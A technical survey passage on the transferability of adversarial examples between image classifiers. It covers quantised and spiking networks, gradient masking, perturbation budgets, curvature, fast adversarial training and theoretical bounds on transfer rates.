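Quantised networks store and process numbers at low precision, often 8 bits instead of 32, so they can run on small devices. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) attacked 8-bit models through a surrogate fitted to their outputs. This reduced accuracy by over 20% more than ZOO and other attacks in the same category, and the paper suggests gradient masking as the likely reason. Some other query attacks were more successful, but they needed thousands of queries for each image, while the surrogate needed 50,000 queries only once.

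*AERIAL* (2026) found no such masking in 8-bit models that classify recordings of brain activity. One model, quantised in two ways, kept 22.57% and 22.52% accuracy under direct attacks, and 22.78% and 22.70% under attacks transferred from the full-precision version. The cosine similarity between the second quantised version's gradient and the full-precision gradient was 0.998. The exact gradient of a rounded computation is zero almost everywhere, so the direct attacks presumably used a differentiable approximation. If so, the two studies are compatible, because rounding defeats attacks that rely on small finite differences but not attacks that use such an approximation.

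The evidence is less clear at lower precision. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that low-bit networks resist ordinary gradient attacks better at small budgets but lose accuracy faster as the budget grows. Adversarial patches, which replace a small region of the image, still transferred from a 32-bit model to 8-, 4- and 2-bit ones. Patches and small changes to every pixel have very different budgets, so comparing them does not test prediction 3.

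Spiking networks have a similar problem. Their units send a pulse when an internal value crosses a threshold and otherwise send nothing, so training already requires a differentiable stand-in for the jump. (This is called a "surrogate gradient", but it involves no surrogate model.) *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven stand-ins and found that the choice greatly affected the success of direct attacks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking only with the stand-in used in training can make a network seem more robust than it is, and instead tries several until one works.

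Stronger stand-ins have since lowered estimates of robustness. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a better stand-in with an attack that adapts its step size, and concludes that earlier work significantly overestimated these networks' robustness.

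### Transfer as a diagnostic

Comparing the two kinds of attack is an easy way to check a claim of robustness. Let D be the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget fools the target. A direct attack finds such a perturbation for a share d of the images and a transferred attack for a share t, and neither can exceed D. If t is greater than d, then D is too, so the direct evaluation was too weak. If t is smaller than d, D could still be anywhere between d and 100%.

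Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive than comparing their totals. Suppose the direct attack fools a target on 30 of 100 images and the transferred attack fools it on 25, including 10 where the direct attack failed. The direct attack has the higher total, but the target is vulnerable on at least 40 images. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack on each image.

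They list other warning signs: a single-step direct attack beats an iterative one, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to reach 100% success.

These signs show that the attack was poor, but the model's gradients may not be the cause. Rajhans and Khawarev found that FGSM beat ten-step PGD on an ordinary neural network, and they attribute this to PGD's repeated projection back into the permitted region. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can change a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. On the UNSW-NB15 data, making the steps ten times as long reduced average accuracy under PGD from 0.761 to 0.674, which made PGD stronger than FGSM (0.713).

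Some studies draw a conclusion from finding that transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones. *MPD-SGR* (2025), a defence for spiking networks, reports this result and finds that its method helps against both kinds of attack. It takes this as a sign that its robustness does not come from masked gradients. Weaker transferred attacks would be expected from a model without masking, but a poorly aligned surrogate would also produce weak transferred attacks, even if the direct attack had done badly.

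Comparing a transferred attack with a single-step direct one can miss a large weakness, as it did for the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on perturbations from other models. The best of 20 transferred attacks raised the error rate of one such Inception v3 to only 33.4%, below the 43.3% from the single-step direct attack. But a direct attack with a random first step was about as effective as on the earlier adversarially trained network, where it raised the error rate to 64.8%. The weightless classifiers with one threshold per pixel are a more extreme case. They resisted most transferred attacks but not a direct search, though the search had a different budget. Coutinho and colleagues relate their transfer results to earlier warnings that non-smooth preprocessing can make a model look robust to attacks that do not account for it.

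## Large perturbation budgets

If the target's loss were exactly linear, a larger budget would only scale up a transferred attack. The attack's gain would grow in proportion to the budget (prediction 1), and for l2 budgets this gain would remain the same fraction of the direct gain (prediction 2). On a curved loss, both predictions fail once the budget is large enough, but how large depends on the models.

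### What counts as large

The earlier target has a gradient of norm 2 and an alignment of 0.3 with the surrogate. If the curvature is −1 along both the transferred and the direct perturbation, then to second order the transferred gain is 0.6ε − ½ε² and the direct gain is 2ε − ½ε². If the curvature is +1 along both, the ½ε² terms are added instead of subtracted.

| Budget | Linear prediction | Gain, curvature −1 | Gain, curvature +1 | Share of direct gain, curvature −1 | Share of direct gain, curvature +1 |
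|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 28% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 18% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.44 | 0% | 46% |

With a curvature of −1, the transferred gain peaks at 0.18 when the budget is 0.6 and falls back to zero at the crossover budget of 1.2. The linear analysis predicts a gain of 0.72 at that budget. With a curvature of +1, the gain there is 1.44, twice the prediction. In both cases, the transferred gain as a share of the direct gain starts near the alignment of 0.3 but moves away from it as the budget grows, so prediction 2 also fails.

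If the curvature is negative, an attacker with a budget of 1.2 would do better to use only half of it. But they would need to know the target's curvature to stop at the right point. An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss will usually use the whole budget.

The peak lies at ‖g‖ cos θ / |κ|, so whether a budget is large or small depends on the target's gradient, the alignment and the curvature. If the target's gradient had norm 4 instead of 2, the peak would move to 1.2, the budget at which the attack on the first target gains nothing. For the first target, a surrogate with an alignment of 0.6 would also move the peak to 1.2, provided the curvature along its perturbation were still −1.

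Real networks differ just as much. At 4/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested was far from linear, but the same network was close to linear after adversarial fine-tuning. The same l-infinity budget can also produce different success rates on different datasets. In experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, untargeted attacks from standard surrogates at 4/255 succeeded on 42% to 71% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 8% to 18% on ImageNette. The ImageNette images are seven times as wide and high, so the same budget allows a maximum l2 norm seven times as large. The surrogates and targets also differ between the datasets, but neither norm alone shows how large the budget is for a given pair of models.

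### Why rising success does not confirm linearity

Success rates almost always rise with the perturbation budget, but this is weak evidence for the linear analysis. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the share of images that the best possible attack can fool never falls as the budget grows, whatever the shape of the loss. A transferred attack has no such guarantee, but almost any account of transfer would still predict a rise.

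The way success rates rise with the budget doesn't show whether the target's loss is linear either, because we usually don't know how much the loss must increase on each image before the target fails. Suppose the gain in loss is exactly 0.6ε on every image, and the required gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Budgets of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 then give success rates of 24%, 48% and 96%. Now suppose a second target has the same slope but a curvature of +1, so the same budgets give gains of 0.32, 0.80 and 2.24. If 24% of the images need a gain below 0.32, 48% need one below 0.80 and 96% need one below 2.24, the success rates are identical, even though the second target's loss is far from linear.

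A better test records the target's loss at each budget and divides the actual gain by the predicted one, as Li and colleagues did for direct attacks on quantum classifiers. Another useful sign is an image that the target misclassifies at one budget but classifies correctly at a larger one. A linear classifier never recovers like this if the perturbation keeps its direction. FGSM perturbations keep their direction as the budget grows, except where pixel values reach their limits, so recovery under FGSM is evidence of curvature. PGD may follow a different path at each budget, so recovery under PGD is weaker evidence.

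### Surrogate rankings that change with the budget

If the loss were linear, the better of two surrogates for a given image would be the same at every budget. With an l2 budget, it would be the better-aligned one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the order can change with the budget. The table gives success rates for PGD attacks from ResNet18 surrogates on a DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

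| Attack | Training of the surrogate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Standard | 70.7% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | Penalty on the input gradient | 63.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Targeted | Standard | 34.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Targeted | Penalty on the input gradient | 28.8% | 75.2% | 92.7% |

The standard surrogate is better at 4/255 and worse at both larger budgets. The untargeted gap at 4/255 is 7 points, well outside the error bars of about 2 points on each figure. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, the order changed in the same way, but the standard surrogate's results varied by about 7 points between runs, which is more than the gap at 4/255.

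The reversal occurs only on DenseNet121. Against the other three targets, the surrogate with the gradient penalty was better at every budget. But the budget had a similar effect on all four targets. The next table shows the penalised surrogate's lead over the standard one, in percentage points, at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

| Target | Untargeted lead | Targeted lead |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8.0 / 16.1 / 7.1 | 7.4 / 31.4 / 34.2 |
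| VGG16 | 13.3 / 21.8 / 9.1 | 7.9 / 30.1 / 33.2 |
| InceptionV3 | 2.9 / 13.7 / 6.5 | 2.1 / 21.4 / 26.3 |
| DenseNet121 | −7.0 / 3.9 / 1.3 | −6.1 / 6.4 / 7.3 |

Between 4/255 and 8/255, the penalised surrogate improved relative to the standard one in all eight comparisons. DenseNet121 differed mainly in its starting point, perhaps because the standard ResNet18 was already well aligned with it. At 16/255, the penalised surrogate's leads in untargeted attacks shrank again because both surrogates approached 100% success. Its lead kept growing in targeted attacks, where success rates had more room to rise.

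A second reversal affects more targets. Another surrogate had a penalty on the derivatives of its scores instead of its loss. In untargeted attacks at 4/255, it beat the surrogate with the input-gradient penalty on all four targets, by 10 to 20 points, but at 8/255 it was slightly behind on three of them. Its average alignment with VGG16 was higher (0.185, compared with 0.139), so the better-aligned surrogate had a clear advantage only at the smaller budget.

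The earlier finding that strong adversarial training makes a surrogate worse also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 5 was a worse surrogate than a standard ResNet50 for attacking image classifiers from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. At 16/255, it was better against two of them and about equally good against the third.

| Service | Standard, 8/255 | Strong adversarial training, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Strong adversarial training, 16/255 |
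|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.4% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 16.0% |
| Baidu | 30.0% | 22.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba | 18.6% | 15.6% | 52.2% | 60.0% |

All these rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 images. The gaps of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance, but the relative improvement at the larger budget appears on all three services. Mild adversarial training, with an l2 budget of 1, was still better than either at both budgets.

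Zhang, Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly attack success correlated with each property of the surrogate. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A positive correlation with smoothness means attacks made on smoother surrogates succeeded more often.

| Target | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.84 / 0.76 |
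| VGG16 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.82 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.48 / 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.74 / 0.65 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.42 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.59 |

One proposed explanation is that the surrogate's gradient hardly changes over a short distance, so its direction at the clean image matters most. Over a longer distance, a good starting direction stays useful only if the surrogate is smooth enough.

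The pattern is weaker on ImageNette. From 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with smoothness rose for all four targets, but the correlation with alignment fell by more than 0.04 for only one. Alignment remained the better predictor at every budget. This may be because 16/255 is effectively a smaller budget for those models, since untargeted attacks from the standard surrogate succeeded only 44% to 81% of the time at that budget.

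These results are evidence of curvature, but not proof, because the ranking of surrogates by average success rate can change with the budget even when every loss is linear. Suppose the target's gradient has norm 1 on every image, and the target fails once its loss has risen by 0.5. Surrogate A's alignment is 0.5 on half the images and 0.05 on the rest, while surrogate B's is 0.25 on all of them. At a budget of 1, A fools the target on half the images and B on none. At a budget of 2, A still fools it on half, but B fools it on all. To rule this out, a study would have to compare alignments image by image. The main evidence for curvature is the growing correlation with smoothness, which the linear formula does not predict.

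### Training that overfits one budget

Large budgets also cause problems in adversarial training with FGSM. The trained network may resist this single-step attack but remain vulnerable to others, as Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a form of this failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness within a single epoch. A random step before FGSM, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, did not prevent it.

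*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that the failure can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters (small patterns of weights that the network applies across the image). In an extreme case, one filter is enough to make the network highly nonlinear near an image, so FGSM no longer finds a strong perturbation.

A larger training budget makes catastrophic overfitting more likely because FGSM then relies on the gradient over a longer distance. Training examples at the far end of that distance do not directly constrain the loss in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, trains the network to keep its gradients aligned at different points within the budget. This alignment is within one model, not between surrogate and target. GradAlign made FGSM training work at larger l-infinity budgets and narrowed the gap to PGD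 training, but it slowed training because it requires differentiating through the gradient.

*SORA* measured the loss at different perturbation sizes for a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting in training at 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly higher at 6/255, so some images misclassified at 2/255 must have been classified correctly at 6/255. The paper also tested steps against the gradient, which should make a linear classifier more confident in the right answer. Accuracy stayed high after a step of 2/255 but fell sharply at 6/255.

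The paper calls this pattern epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to handle the narrow set of points that the training attack reaches, and its decision boundary wraps around them. Its accuracy under FGSM at the training budget can even exceed its accuracy on clean images, while its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Both attacks are direct, so these results do not measure transfer. A perturbation from another model would probably miss the narrow protected region.

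To avoid the failure, SORA's training method estimates where the loss stops rising. It compares the network's gradient g before a trial step with its gradient g′ afterwards. If the step changes every value by α in the direction p = sign(g), and the loss curves downward at a constant rate, the loss peaks at a step size of

α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

Here ‖g‖₁ is the slope along p before the step, and p·g′ is the slope after it. In the example at the start of this section, a step of 0.1 with a curvature of −1 lowers the slope from 0.6 to 0.5. The formula gives 0.1/(1 − 0.5/0.6) = 0.6, the step size at which the gain peaked. In practice, the method replaces the α in the numerator with a small constant, takes its estimate from earlier batches of images and limits the result to twice the training budget. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimate, so the network cannot adapt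 to one size.

The same perturbation budget can be small for one task and large for another. With a training budget of 8/255, the method almost always used the largest permitted step on CIFAR-10, but it kept shortening the step on PathMNIST, a collection of small colour images of colorectal tissue. Without the step-size estimate, the PathMNIST network's accuracy under PGD dropped from 45.6% to 17.2%, although its clean accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.9%.

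N-FGSM, an earlier method that adds strong random noise before the single step, had a similar problem on PathMNIST. With the same training budget, its networks kept 15.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on a 100-class version of ImageNet but only 1.9% on PathMNIST. SORA's networks kept 18.6% and 35.5%, respectively.

### Clipping and ceilings

Clipping is one effect of a larger budget that can look like curvature but has nothing to do with it. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attack cannot brighten a white pixel or darken a black one. If pixel values were spread evenly over that range and unrelated to the gradient, clipping would remove a fraction ε/2 of the change that FGSM attempts, or about 3% at ε = 16/255 and 12.5% at ε = 0.25.

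On a linear loss, the gain would then grow in proportion to ε − ½ε², the same form that negative curvature produces. Clipping is therefore a minor concern for most attacks on photographs but a serious one at the larger budgets common on MNIST. Digits also have many pixels that are exactly black, where clipping removes every downward change at every budget. This makes the gain smaller but keeps it proportional to ε. A test of the linear analysis can avoid the problem by computing the predicted gain from the perturbation that remains after clipping.

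Another problem is that success rates close to 100% hide differences between attacks. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, all six kinds of surrogate that Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained with a smoothness or sharpness penalty had untargeted success rates between 98.3% and 100% on every target, so their order means little. Their targeted rates at the same budget ranged from 66.5% to 99.9%, which makes targeted results more useful for comparing surrogates at large budgets.

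Comparing failure rates instead of success rates can also help. On DenseNet121, the input-gradient penalty's lead over standard training in untargeted success rate shrank from 3.9 points at 8/255 to 1.3 points at 16/255, but its relative advantage in failure rate grew. Attacks from the standard surrogate failed about twice as often as those from the penalised surrogate at 8/255 (7.0% compared with 3.1%) and 14 times as often at 16/255 (1.4% compared with 0.1%).

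The ceiling may also distort the correlations at 16/255. When most of the good surrogates are near 100% success, the remaining variation comes largely from the poor ones. Part of the apparent decline in the importance of alignment could therefore come from the reduced variation among good surrogates rather than from a change in how transfer works.

### Random noise and changes to the true label

At a large budget, a perturbation may succeed just because it is large. To find out how much the surrogate contributes, a study needs to compare the attack with random noise of the same size in the same norm. Random noise should change a linear loss only slightly, because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

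On a curved loss, the linear effects of noise still average out, but the curvature does not. For random perturbations of l2 length ε, the average gain to second order is

½ε² × the average eigenvalue of the target's Hessian

If that average is positive, the damage from noise grows with the square of the budget, while the linear part of a transferred attack's effect grows only in proportion to the budget. Suppose noise fools a target on 2% of images at a small budget and 60% at a large one, while a transferred attack fools it on 30% and 90%. The attack's success rate has tripled, but noise alone could account for most of its successes at the larger budget. The weightless intrusion detectors came close to this situation.

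A large enough perturbation can also change what the image shows. If it turns a 3 into something people would read as an 8, a target model that classifies it as an 8 is correct, but the usual counting rules record a successful attack. In the extreme case of an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier could then get more than 10% of the images right, regardless of its gradient.

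*SORA* reduced the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of human kidney cells, partly to keep the changes imperceptible and partly to avoid altering the true class. It kept 8/255 for PathMNIST, although it notes that the classes there are closer together than in CIFAR-10. No single budget is safe for every dataset, and people have to look at the images to determine when labels begin to change.

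Perturbations that change an input's true class are especially misleading in studies of transfer. Any accurate model will change its prediction in response, regardless of its gradient or the shape of its decision boundary, so the results look like perfect transfer.

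## Theories of transfer that include curvature

The linear analysis has no term for curvature, so it cannot show when low alignment between two models protects one from attacks computed on the other. Some theories add this term, while others drop the linear approximation and explain transfer by the models' average behaviour or the shape of the data.

### Close boundaries with orthogonal gradients

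In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted to build ensembles whose members are not all fooled by the same attack. One earlier approach trained the members to have orthogonal gradients, which should work if prediction 4 is right. The paper illustrates that this isn't enough, because two decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together and still be orthogonal almost everywhere.

Two models can have orthogonal gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly identical decision boundaries. Let w(x₂) be a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that stays between −0.005 and 0.005. The surrogate's score for the wrong class, minus its score for the correct one, is x₁ − 1 − w(x₂), and the target's is x₁ − 1 + w(x₂). Where w rises, the surrogate's gradient is (1, −1) and the target's is (1, 1), and where w falls, they swap. The gradients are orthogonal everywhere except at the corners, but the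 two boundaries are never more than 0.01 apart.

From a clean input at the origin, a step along the surrogate's gradient crosses both boundaries at a length of about 1.41. A step along the target's own gradient needs about the same length. The linear analysis, however, predicts that the transferred attack has no effect on the target.

The example depends on very strong curvature. Neighbouring stretches of the zigzag have midpoints only 0.01 apart, but their gradients differ by a vector of length 2, so the finite-difference curvature is 200. If the curvature could not exceed 1, the same change in gradient would require a distance of at least 2, and the boundaries could not stay both orthogonal and close.

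Yang and colleagues therefore train ensembles with two penalties, one on the absolute cosine between the members' gradients and one meant to make each member smooth. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles with and without the smoothness penalty under direct attacks with an l-infinity budget.

| Dataset and attack | Budget | Alignment penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.1 | 66.2% | 95.6% |
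| MNIST, PGD | 0.1 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.02 | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.01 | 0.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble trained only for low gradient alignment had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD with half the budget. Such a gap usually means that the loss curves sharply near the data. Training had apparently made the gradients orthogonal without making the ensemble robust.

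These figures do not measure transfer between members. The smoothness penalty also confuses the comparison, because it penalises the largest gradient found near each training image and so limits how much any attack can raise the loss, transferred or not. Direct tests of transfer still support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues also attacked each member with perturbations computed on the others. These attacks transferred readily within GAL, an earlier ensemble trained for low alignment but not for smoothness, and much less within Yang and colleagues' ensemble.

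### The lower bound

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the transfer rate of a targeted attack. They count a transfer only if the surrogate and target models both classify the clean image correctly and both assign the perturbed image to the attacker's chosen class.

The proof assumes an l2 budget ε and an attack that succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α. Both models must also have a global smoothness constant of at most β. Then

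transfer rate ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(ε + c_G) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε + c_G)] √(2 − 2S)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on clean images, and S is the smallest alignment over all inputs and labels.

The terms c_F and c_G convert losses into distances. An attack succeeds on a model if the loss for the chosen class falls to the lowest loss of any class at the attacked input. Dividing the required change in loss by the gradient's length gives the distance the perturbation must move along the gradient, which is negative because the loss must fall. c_G is this distance for the hardest input on the target model, and c_F is the distance for the easiest input on the surrogate.

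The proof accounts for curvature by subtracting ½βε² from the required change in the target's loss and adding it to the required change in the surrogate's loss, before dividing by the gradients' lengths. Both adjustments lower the guarantee.

For a perfect attack (α = 0) and models with no natural errors, the bound simplifies to

transfer rate ≥ (c_G − c_F − ε√(2 − 2S))/(ε + c_G)

Suppose c_F = −ε, the most favourable value possible for a perfect attack, and c_G = −½ε, so fooling the target never takes more than half the budget. The bound is then 1 − 2√(2 − 2S), which is positive only if the alignment S exceeds 0.875. It guarantees a transfer rate of at least 37% at S = 0.95 and 72% at S = 0.99.

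The bound is loose even in this favourable case. With c_F = −ε, the perturbation must point directly along the surrogate's gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss for the chosen class. It therefore extends at least Sε along the target's gradient. Transfer requires at most ½ε, so the attack always transfers once S exceeds 0.5.

The proof loses this information in two steps. First, it allows for misalignment wasting ε√(2 − 2S) of the attacker's budget, which is half the budget at an alignment of 0.875. This perturbation actually wastes ε(1 − S), or an eighth of the budget. Second, the proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds a probability using only an average. At 0.875, transfer is still certain after the first step, but the second reduces the guaranteed probability of transfer to zero.

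Measured alignments are mostly far too low for the bound to be informative. Even if c_G were zero, S would have to exceed 0.5. The ResNet18 surrogates that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested against a VGG16 had average alignments of at most about 0.22, and the smallest alignment at any input cannot be higher than the average. The strongly regularised linear SVMs in the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues had an alignment of 0.88. With the values above, that would guarantee a transfer rate of about 2%.

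Any curvature makes the requirement on S stricter. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the gradients have norm 2, β is 1, and the values of c_F and c_G above do not yet include curvature. The curvature adjustment is then ½ × 1 × 0.25/2 = 0.0625, or an eighth of the budget. It moves c_F to −0.875ε and c_G to −0.625ε, so S must exceed 0.969. If β is 2, the bound gives no guarantee even for perfectly aligned models.

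Yang and colleagues mainly use the fact that the bound rises with alignment and falls as β grows. But a rising lower bound does not prove that transfer rises, especially when the bound is negative, since any transfer rate then satisfies it.

### The upper bound

The upper bound is more relevant to a defender. It adds the assumption that no input gradient of either model is longer than B, and applies to both targeted and untargeted attacks:

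transfer rate ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G)/(ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²)

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on clean images. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label on any clean image, and S̄ is the largest alignment at any input. If the denominator is zero or negative, there is no bound.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. A single perturbation works best against both models when it points halfway between their gradients. The attack also raises the loss for the correct label by at most εB plus a curvature term, and this εB accounts for the 1 in the brackets. The denominator is the clean loss that at least one model must already have for the attack to fool both.

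Suppose each model has an average clean loss of 0.05, with ℓ_min = 4, B = 2 and ε = 0.5.

| Curvature limit β | Orthogonal gradients | Identical gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 4.9% | At most 5.7% |
| 8 | At most 34% | No bound |

Orthogonal gradients hardly help when β is 1, because the bound is already low for two identical models, where transfer is the same as a direct attack. Without curvature, the largest budget the bound covers is ℓ_min/(2B) for identical gradients and about ℓ_min/(1.71B) for orthogonal ones, a difference of 17%. So the theorem guarantees that transfer is rare mostly at budgets where direct attacks also rarely succeed.

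Real classifiers also rarely have a large ℓ_min. If either model misclassifies one clean image with 90% confidence, ℓ_min is at most 0.11. With B = 2 and orthogonal gradients, the bound then covers l2 budgets only up to about 0.03. (The stated definition for targeted attacks is stricter still, since it includes images that really belong to the chosen class. The untargeted version excludes correct labels.)

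### A version with local curvature

ReLU networks have no finite global smoothness constant, so neither bound strictly applies to them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replace β with σ̄, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any image from the data distribution. σ̄ is never larger than β, and researchers can estimate it from samples.

The proof in their appendix gives, for untargeted attacks,

transfer rate ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)]/(ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c_G)] √(2 − 2S)

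where γ_F and γ_G are the error rates on clean images. This has the same form as the untargeted bound by Yang and colleagues. The signs of c_F and c_G differ from the targeted version because the attacker now wants to raise the loss for the correct label. Each model has its own σ̄, and a smoother surrogate has a larger c_F, which raises the bound.

The argument has a gap, because the remainder of a Taylor expansion depends on the curvature somewhere between the clean image and the attacked one, and σ̄ covers only the clean images. Suppose a target's loss is exactly linear up to a distance of 0.1 from every image and constant beyond that. Its curvature at every image is zero, so the loss counts as linear under the theorem, but a step of length 0.5 gains only a fifth of what the tangent predicts. The proof works if σ̄ is the largest curvature anywhere within the budget, but that is much harder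 to measure. ReLU networks have the same problem, because their slope jumps between the clean image and the attacked one.

The theorem also uses the worst alignment and the worst curvature, while the experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured averages of both. They found that these averages correlate strongly with transfer, which is good evidence that alignment and smoothness matter. But the correlations don't test the bound, which would be negative at the alignments measured on CIFAR-10 under any plausible value of c_G.

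Neither version covers step-function targets such as decision trees, for which S is undefined and β has no finite value. A decision tree's Hessian is zero at every image, but setting the curvature to zero for that reason would treat the tree as a constant function.

### Why smoothness can raise or lower transfer

Yang and colleagues make models smoother to reduce transfer, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues make surrogates smoother to increase it. These results are compatible because smoothness keeps the alignment measured at the clean input roughly the same over a wider region, whether that alignment is high or low.

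If a gradient has norm ‖g‖ and changes by at most βε within the budget ε, its direction can turn by at most arcsin(βε/‖g‖). The table shows how much the alignment between two models' gradients can change if both have norm 2 at the clean input and the budget is 0.5.

| Curvature limit β | Largest turn of each gradient | Alignment of 0 can become | Alignment of 0.3 can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9° | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
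| 1 | 14.5° | −0.48 to 0.48 | −0.20 to 0.72 |
| 4 | 90° | anything | anything |

When β is 0.2, gradients that are orthogonal at the clean input stay nearly orthogonal throughout the perturbation budget, and models whose gradients start with an alignment of 0.3 keep a usable shared direction. When β is 4, the alignment at the clean input does not guarantee any particular alignment along the rest of the path.

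The surrogates that transferred well had low but positive alignment with their targets, and even low alignment is useful when the perturbation budget is large enough. Yang and colleagues instead train models to have alignment near zero, so smoothness preserves a direction that does little damage to the target. The results for label smoothing fit this explanation, since label smoothing made surrogates smoother but much less aligned with their targets, and they transferred worse.

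The effect of smoothing also depends on which model is smoothed. An attacker can change only the surrogate, whereas a defender who trains an ensemble smooths every possible target in it. A perturbation orthogonal to the target's gradient can raise the target's loss by at most ½βε², where ε is the perturbation budget and β is the smoothness constant of the target, not the surrogate. With ε = 0.5, this bound is 0.125 for β = 1 and 1.0 for β = 8. An increase of 1.0 is also what the linear approximation gives for a direct attack with the same budget on a target whose gradient has norm 2.

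### A bound without gradients

Yang and colleagues also prove a result for two-class problems that needs no gradients and therefore covers decision trees. Suppose both models have an error rate of at most e on clean inputs, and the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − a. Let ρ be the total variation distance between clean and attacked inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. The attack then fools the target with probability at least

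1 − a − 2e − ρ

With a = 0.01, e = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the guarantee is 85%. The reasoning is that two accurate models rarely disagree on clean inputs, so they cannot disagree much more often on inputs with nearly the same distribution.

However, an attack with a small ρ is unusual. If attacked images are distributed almost like clean ones, an accurate surrogate also classifies almost all of them correctly, so when its prediction changes, the true class has usually changed too. Ordinary adversarial perturbations leave patterns that clean images do not have, so their ρ is probably close to 1, where the guarantee disappears.

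### Flat minima over many surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat transfer as a problem of generalisation. A trained model should work on data it has not seen, and an adversarial example should work on models it has not met. They assume that surrogates and targets come from two probability distributions over models, and define the attacker's objective as the average loss over the target distribution. (The attacker's loss is low when the attack works, so the attacker looks for a minimum.)

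Their limit on this average has three parts:

- the attacker's average loss on the surrogates actually used
- a penalty for sharpness, meaning how quickly that loss rises when the adversarial example moves slightly
- a penalty for the difference between the surrogate and target distributions

Curvature therefore matters at the adversarial example, not at the clean input. An example at the bottom of a narrow dip in the surrogates' loss may fail on the target if the corresponding dip in the target's loss is slightly displaced, so an example in a wide, flat basin is more likely to transfer.

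The theory builds on the PAC-Bayes theorem, which limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on its training data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard theorem adds at least

√(ln(n/p)/(2(n − 1)))

to the average over n training samples, where p is the accepted probability that the limit fails. If the samples are surrogate models and p is 0.05, the addition is 0.54 for 10 surrogates and 0.07 for 1,000. The standard theorem also requires training and test samples to come from the same distribution, which a ResNet surrogate and a transformer target do not. A limit that must allow for this difference as well is unlikely to give useful numbers for a handful of surrogates.

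Zheng and colleagues measure the difference between two models by counting only the discrepancies that affect adversarial examples. This is sensible, because two networks can have completely different weights and still make the same mistakes. But an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot compute this quantity. The attack Zheng and colleagues propose therefore uses surrogates with varied weaknesses, in the hope that some of them resemble the target.

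The attack also searches directly for flat regions. For each surrogate, it finds a small change that makes the current adversarial example less effective, then improves the example under that change. On CIFAR-10 and a standard set of ImageNet-style images, Zheng and colleagues report higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks, and find that flatness and varied surrogates both contribute. These results support using both, but they don't show that the bound is close to the actual transfer rate, since a very loose bound can still lead to a good attack.

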